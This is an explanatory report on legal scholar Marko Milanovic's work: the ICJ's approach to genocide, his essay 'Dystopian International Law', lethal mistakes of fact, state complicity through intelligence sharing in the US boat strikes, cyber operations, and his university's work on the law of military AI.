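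The second part, EJIL:Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach*, Part II (2026), followed on 21 November and covered the evidence in more detail. A UN fact-finding mission had used the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", as OHCHR did in Belarus. The court therefore treated the mission's findings with some caution, but found its methods rigorous. It gave considerable weight to a separate UN investigative mechanism that collects evidence to a criminal standard. Milanovic saw little new in any of this. If he is right, the court has become more flexible in what it will infer from its sources, more than in which sources it accepts.

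His finding of continuity is therefore less reassuring than it seems. He had defined a change as a real departure from an earlier position, explicit or implicit, that could affect outcomes. Judges can reach a different result by applying a strict test less strictly, just as they can by rewriting it. Milanovic's same-day post left open whether Serbia would have lost the earlier cases under the new approach. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, were more critical. They thought the approach made genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that this would not necessarily strengthen the Genocide Convention.

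The judgment also matters for the pending litigation over Gaza, particularly in its treatment of IHL. The court confirmed that a killing can count as an act of genocide even if IHL permitted it, although compliance with IHL may be relevant to intent. Milanovic agreed and noted that this made little practical difference in Myanmar, where most victims were already in the army's hands, whereas most deaths in Gaza resulted from the fighting itself. EJIL:Talk! published a separate post on the question, *Awful but Lawful?* (2026), five days later.

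### "Dystopian International Law"

Most of Milanovic's commentary deals with one event at a time, but in *Dystopian International Law*, Milanovic (2026) asked what might become of the international legal system as a whole. The essay, in the *American Journal of International Law*, reviews Hannah Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), on the Nazi and Soviet regimes, and Anne Applebaum's *Autocracy, Inc.* (2024), on how present-day autocrats help one another stay rich and in power. Milanovic also writes openly about his own life, saying that he has lived through three dictatorships, "kind of", in Yugoslavia and Serbia.

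He begins with the charge that international law has failed. He argues that states break the rules on force, human rights and armed conflict for political reasons, not because the rules are badly drafted, just as the wording of Mexican law is not why murders in Mexico go unpunished. Power is still concentrated in national governments, he argues, so the quality of the international order depends mostly on how well states are ordered at home. He points out that strong legal protections for democracy in the European Union did not stop democracy from declining in Hungary or Poland. He made a similar point to Völkerrechtsblog in 2023, saying that law reflects the society it regulates, but the tone here is much darker.

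Milanovic sees three possible futures for the existing order: complete collapse, perhaps in a world war; partial collapse that leaves authoritarian states dominant; or a revival of the liberal order. He considers partial collapse the most likely and an early revival the least likely, but says he has no hard evidence for calculating probabilities. He mentions AI only in passing, alongside climate change, as a threat that could accompany total collapse.

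The most original part of the essay describes what international law would look like under partial collapse. Autocrats would keep much of it, because they also need to trade, fly aircraft across borders and pursue criminals. They would have little reason to repeal human rights treaties, because they could more easily praise the treaties while defunding or capturing the institutions that apply them. Milanovic gives the UN Convention on Cybercrime, a Russian initiative that opened for signature in 2025, as an example of law that suits such governments. Every state has an interest in catching cybercriminals, but the treaty's arrangements for sharing electronic evidence could also help governments pursue dissidents abroad.

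He also draws on his own UN experience. OHCHR's 2022 report on China's treatment of the Uyghurs contains one sentence on possible crimes against humanity, and Milanovic suspects that officials softened it during drafting. He adds in a footnote that, as a former expert on the Belarus examination, he "can imagine a great deal".

Some of the essay's evidence is weaker. Milanovic says that China has a better record than many Western democracies on the rules against using force and has fought no war since Korea, but it fought India in 1962 and invaded Vietnam in 1979. He also calls rising autocracy the main cause of the present collapse. Yet he accepts that a democracy was committing the violations in Gaza with other democracies' help, and that Western states had made Russia's arguments over Ukraine easier to make by stretching the concept of self-defence. Gaza and Ukraine are two of the three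 catastrophes he opens with, so he needed to do more to show that autocracy is the main cause.

In the last part, Milanovic writes that under such governments a few lawyers are true believers, many more are opportunists or afraid, and some resist. His model is his late friend and mentor Vojin Dimitrijević, whose 1985 book on state terror, published in communist Yugoslavia, did not accuse the country of any. Dimitrijević became bolder under Slobodan Milošević, and lost his post at Belgrade for opposing a 1998 law that gave the state control of universities. Milanovic asks lawyers in democracies, who risk much less, to call out their own governments' breaches and to defend the UN's human rights bodies from capture and underfunding. He does not expect that to be enough, and tells those who want to do more to go into politics.

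## From intelligence sharing and cyber operations to military AI

Milanovic's work on military operations often concerns what a government knew, or wrongly believed, when it used force or helped another state use it. He has written, for example, about lethal mistakes and about intelligence that allies use for unlawful killings. His separate work on surveillance and cyber operations grew out of his scholarship on human rights abroad.

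### Lethal mistakes

A mistake of fact is a false factual belief that someone acts on, such as that an airliner is a military aircraft. In July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Milanovic and Sangeeta Shah, then colleagues at Nottingham, submitted a brief on the case to the European Court of Human Rights in 2021. According to the University of Nottingham's *HRLC intervenes in ECtHR Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, the brief dealt only with MH17 and covered attribution, jurisdiction and how judges should treat a lethal mistake under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life.

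The general law has no single rule on such mistakes. A state that makes an honest and reasonable mistake usually does not breach human rights law or IHL, provided that it took proper care beforehand. Lawyers disagree about whether the same is true of the ban on the use of force.

The European Court set out its approach in *McCann v. UK* (1995). British soldiers had shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar, wrongly believing that they were about to set off a car bomb. The court accepted that a killing can be justified if it rests on an honest belief, held for good reasons at the time, that later proves false. It did not fault the soldiers, but it held by ten votes to nine that the UK had breached Article 2 because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. The court reasoned similarly about MH17 in July 2025. It thought that whoever fired the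 missile had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but had not taken the steps needed to identify it accurately, so Russia had violated the right to life.

IHL also focuses on precautions, requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Attackers who do so and still hit a civilian building by mistake have generally complied with the law, but an honest attacker who was careless has not. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. *Mistakes in War* (2024) recounts that the US military called the attack a "tragic accident" and disciplined 16 service members, but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime. That conclusion concerns individual guilt and does not settle whether the United States breached its own duty to verify the target.

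The ban on force raises a harder problem, because a state may claim self-defence against an attack that was not happening. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021), about the Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down near Tehran in January 2020, distinguishes several positions. The strictest is that no mistake, however honest and reasonable, can excuse a state. In support, it notes that a state can breach the ban without any guilty state of mind, and cites the Dogger Bank incident of 1904, when Russian warships fired on British fishing boats they had mistaken for Japanese torpedo boats. Russia paid compensation, but the incident is weak authority today because it happened four decades before the UN Charter. The ICJ's *Oil Platforms* judgment (2003) offers better support because it treated the necessity of self-defence as an objective matter, although mistake was not the deciding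 issue in that case.

### The rule on complicity

A state can also share responsibility for a killing carried out by another state. In *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law*, Milanovic (2021) examined when a government becomes complicit by passing information to a military partner. The 135-page article builds on a 2018 workshop at Nottingham for academics and government legal advisers. Lawyers for several governments, armed forces and intelligence agencies read a draft.

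The general rule is Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. A state that aids or assists another in an unlawful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been unlawful had the assisting state committed it. The ICJ accepted this rule as customary law in the Bosnian genocide case.

Suppose one state sends another the location of a house, and the second state bombs it. The first state is complicit only if the bombing was unlawful and the information contributed significantly to it. The information need not have been essential, but trivial help is not enough. In the Commission's view, the help must also be a positive act, so failing to stop a partner does not count. Both states must have an obligation with the same content, though it may come from different treaties. The first state is then responsible for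 its assistance and not for the bombing itself, which can affect how much compensation it owes.

Most of the controversy concerns the assisting state's fault. Article 16 refers only to "knowledge of the circumstances", but the Commission's commentary adds that the state must give the help "with a view to facilitating" the unlawful act. Scholars and governments disagree about which to follow. For example, a state might give an ally information to help it fight terrorists, knowing and regretting that the ally will use it to murder prisoners. That state is complicit if knowledge is enough, but not if the rule requires it to have wanted the murders.

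Milanovic's answer is that any of three forms of fault should be enough:

- Direct intent, where the assisting state wants the unlawful act to happen.
- Indirect intent, where it does not want this but knows that the act will follow in the ordinary course of events.
- Wilful blindness, where it would have had that knowledge if it had not deliberately avoided finding out.

All three depend on what the officials who decided to share the information actually knew, believed or wanted. A government that was merely careless would not be responsible under Article 16.

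This is a sensible way to reconcile the text with the commentary, since many criminal laws already treat a result as intended if the person knows it will follow. But it is still a proposal about how best to read the rule. The words "with a view to" more naturally describe a purpose, and Milanovic acknowledged that the overwhelming majority of states had not said what fault the rule requires.

He argued that IHL and human rights law also have their own complicity rules, with a lower threshold for serious violations. Under these rules, a state can be at fault for knowingly taking a risk that its partner will break the law. Unlike Article 16, which covers only help to other states, they also cover help to armed groups. If one in ten of an ally's air raids is unlawful, a government may not know that its information will contribute to an unlawful raid, but it knows about the risk. In the article,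 he therefore considered what legal difference safeguards make and whether a state can ever justify taking a risk that these rules forbid.

Milanovic was wary of making the rule too broad, because states also share intelligence for good reasons, such as preventing terrorist attacks. He pointed out that officials apply the rule before they share anything, when they can only estimate the risk, while a court usually applies it after people have died.

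The article ends with two scenarios. In the first, intelligence helps a partner commit an unlawful act, such as an unlawful drone strike. In the second, states share and receive intelligence obtained unlawfully, for example by torture. The second scenario fits Article 16 less easily, because a state that receives a confession after the torture has ended has not contributed to that torture, though a standing arrangement to buy such confessions might encourage more. Article 41 of the Commission's articles can apply after the event. It forbids states to help maintain a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, which is a rule, such as the ban on torture, from which states may never depart. Article 41 does not mention knowledge of the breach, because the Commission thought a state could hardly fail to notice such a serious one.

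### Intelligence for US boat strikes

The first scenario became a practical issue in September 2025, when US forces began sinking suspected drug boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. By mid-November they had killed 83 people in about 20 strikes. The UK and Colombia suspended intelligence sharing, and the Netherlands reportedly cut back. Canada told Washington not to use Canadian information for the strikes.

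Michael Schmitt, Marko Milanovic and Ryan Goodman argued in *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* (Just Security, 2025) that the suspensions were legally prudent. Schmitt, who also works at Reading, specialises in the law of armed conflict, and Goodman is a law professor at New York University. The article begins with the legality of the strikes, because helping with a lawful operation would normally be lawful too.

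The Trump administration said that it was fighting an armed conflict against drug cartels and that the people on board were "unlawful combatants". If it were, IHL's looser rules on killing would apply. But a conflict between a state and a non-state group requires both intense armed violence and an opponent with organised armed forces. The authors pointed out that drug trafficking is not armed violence, and that groups such as Tren de Aragua did not appear to have such forces. They conceded that repeated American strikes might eventually make the violence intense enough, but the cartels would still need organised armed forces. They did not think the strikes broke the UN Charter's ban on force, because the ban protects states and the boats were stateless.

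That left human rights law, which allows lethal force only as a last resort against grave threats such as an imminent danger to life. The United States regularly stops smugglers at sea without killing them, so Schmitt, Milanovic and Goodman thought the strikes plainly unnecessary and therefore unlawful. The US government denies that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights applies abroad. They rejected that reading, but their argument did not depend on doing so, because the right to life is also customary law. They also recalled that Marco Rubio, now the secretary of state, had sponsored legislation as a senator condemning extrajudicial killings in the Philippines' war on drugs.

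They then applied the complicity rule. Information about a boat's location could contribute directly to a strike on it, and every partner state has a duty not to kill arbitrarily. On fault, after 20 strikes and an open promise of more, no partner could plausibly claim not to know how the United States might use such information. The authors thought this met even the stricter test in Article 16, so they did not need the lower, risk-based standard, which they admitted was unsettled in human rights law. They doubted that diplomatic assurances would reduce the risk enough. On that reasoning, Canada's condition protected it less than suspension protected the UK.

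The case against the strikes is strong, but the argument that sharing intelligence amounts to complicity is stronger for some kinds of intelligence than for others. A particular boat's position is obviously useful for a strike, whereas a general report on how a cartel is organised may pass through several agencies and never contribute to one. Schmitt and colleagues accepted that complicity depends on what the partner shares. Outsiders would struggle to prove that shared intelligence contributed to a strike, because governments keep these exchanges secret.

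For European partners, much also depends on customary law. Under Article 16, the test is whether the strike would have been unlawful if the UK, say, had carried it out. The European Court has ruled inconsistently on jurisdiction, so it is not certain that the Convention would protect someone on a distant boat killed by a British missile. The customary right to life avoids this problem if it applies everywhere. The three authors had no doubt that the ICJ would hold that it does, but the court has not yet decided such a case.

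Milanovic put the point more simply in Courthouse News' *UK faces questions on complicity in US boat strikes* (2025). He said that sharing intelligence while knowing it could enable the strikes was no different from supplying a gun to a buyer known to be planning a killing. The comparison explains the fault element well, but it makes the decision to share intelligence look easier than it can be. British intelligence had long helped the US Coast Guard intercept smugglers and seize their cargo, and the same information could lead to an arrest or a killing.

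He also worried about the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He said that it "has or can save many thousands of lives" and that Washington was endangering it for little practical benefit. As in the 2021 article, he objected to unlawful use of shared intelligence rather than to sharing in general.

As the strikes continued, Human Rights Watch's *Other Countries Should Push Back on Lawless Executions at Sea* (2025) urged partner governments to avoid complicity, including through intelligence sharing. By March 2026, President Trump had announced a joint operation with Ecuador. Opinio Juris' *On Notice* (2026) also discussed the states that give US forces access to military bases.

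### Surveillance, cyber operations and the ICC

Milanovic's work on digital operations began with surveillance. In a 2015 article, written after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American and British spying, he argued that human rights treaties generally apply when a state intercepts the communications of people abroad. The article extends his earlier argument that a state's duty to respect rights has no territorial limit, since a state can invade someone's privacy from another continent.

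In 2020, he and Schmitt wrote an article about cyber operations during the Covid-19 pandemic. They considered attacks on hospitals and other health services, as well as false information that endangers people's health, and asked when such operations violate another state's sovereignty, the bans on intervention and the use of force, or the rights of the people affected. They also examined states' duties to protect their own populations from hostile operations, and the limits human rights law places on efforts to suppress misinformation.

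Milanovic's (2023) article on coercion, which followed his Reading inaugural lecture, is also useful for analysing cyber operations. He distinguished coercion by extortion, in which one state threatens or harms another to obtain a concession, from coercion that takes away the victim state's control over its own choices. Secretly hacking a foreign election to change the vote count is hard to describe as extortion because the hacker makes no demand, but it deprives the state of control over who governs it.

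The first two editions of the Tallinn Manual, from 2013 and 2017, set out rules on cyber operations with commentary by groups of experts. The manuals do not bind states, but government lawyers often consult them. Milanovic is co-general editor of the forthcoming third edition, according to Just Security, a role that shows his standing in the field.

Milanovic is the ICC Prosecutor's Special Adviser on Cyber-Enabled Crimes. The court's statute contains no separate crime of hacking, so cyber operations matter to the court when they form part of a crime it can already try, such as disabling a hospital's systems during a war to attack the patients. The Prosecutor's office issues policies in its own name, so anything in them about AI would be the office's position and not evidence of Milanovic's personal view.

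### Reading's work on military AI

Milanovic's university has closer links to military AI than his own publications do. On 19 March 2025, Reading and the US Naval War College held a workshop at the university on how the law on the use of force, IHL and international criminal law apply to AI in war. The workshop led to *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), volume 107 of International Law Studies, the journal that had published his complicity article. Milanovic wrote none of the volume's 12 pieces, which include an introduction by Russell Buchan and cover subjects such as self-defence, naval warfare, biometrics and criminal liability. One piece is about AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and give recommendations to military staff, for example on possible targets.

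Reading is also a partner in the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, a guide for military commanders and legal advisers. The manual is a project of the Lieber Institute, part of the US Military Academy at West Point. Schmitt and Sean Watts lead it, with Klaudia Klonowska as managing director. Drafting began in January 2025, and the institute expects the work to extend into 2027. In April 2026, participants at a related workshop discussed state responsibility for AI-enabled operations. The subject is close to Milanovic's own work, but the institute does not name him as a participant in the project.

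Milanovic may have come closest to writing about military AI under his own name in an EJIL:Talk! post, *Improving Fact-Finding for IHL and Harnessing Modern Technology* (Milanovic and Galvis, 2025). Manuel Galvis coordinates a database on IHL compliance at the Raoul Wallenberg Institute. The post begins with the observation that armed forces accused of violations usually deny the facts instead of defending a different reading of the law, according to EJIL:Talk!'s *Manuel Galvis*. It deals with how to establish what happened rather than how armies choose targets, and "modern technology" covers much more than AI.

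No text by Milanovic on military AI has turned up. The University of Reading listed 49 of his publications in April 2024, none with AI in the title. The university's *Items where Division is "School of Law" and Year is 2025*, which runs to August of that year, lists one item by him, an article on state lies as violations of human rights. Neither list rules out later work or a discussion of AI in a piece on another subject. EJIL:Talk!'s *Artificial Intelligence* collects the blog's posts on AI, but the latest, on autonomous weapons and the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, appeared after he stepped down as editor. His "Dystopian International Law" mentions AI in passing, but not in connection with weapons or targeting.
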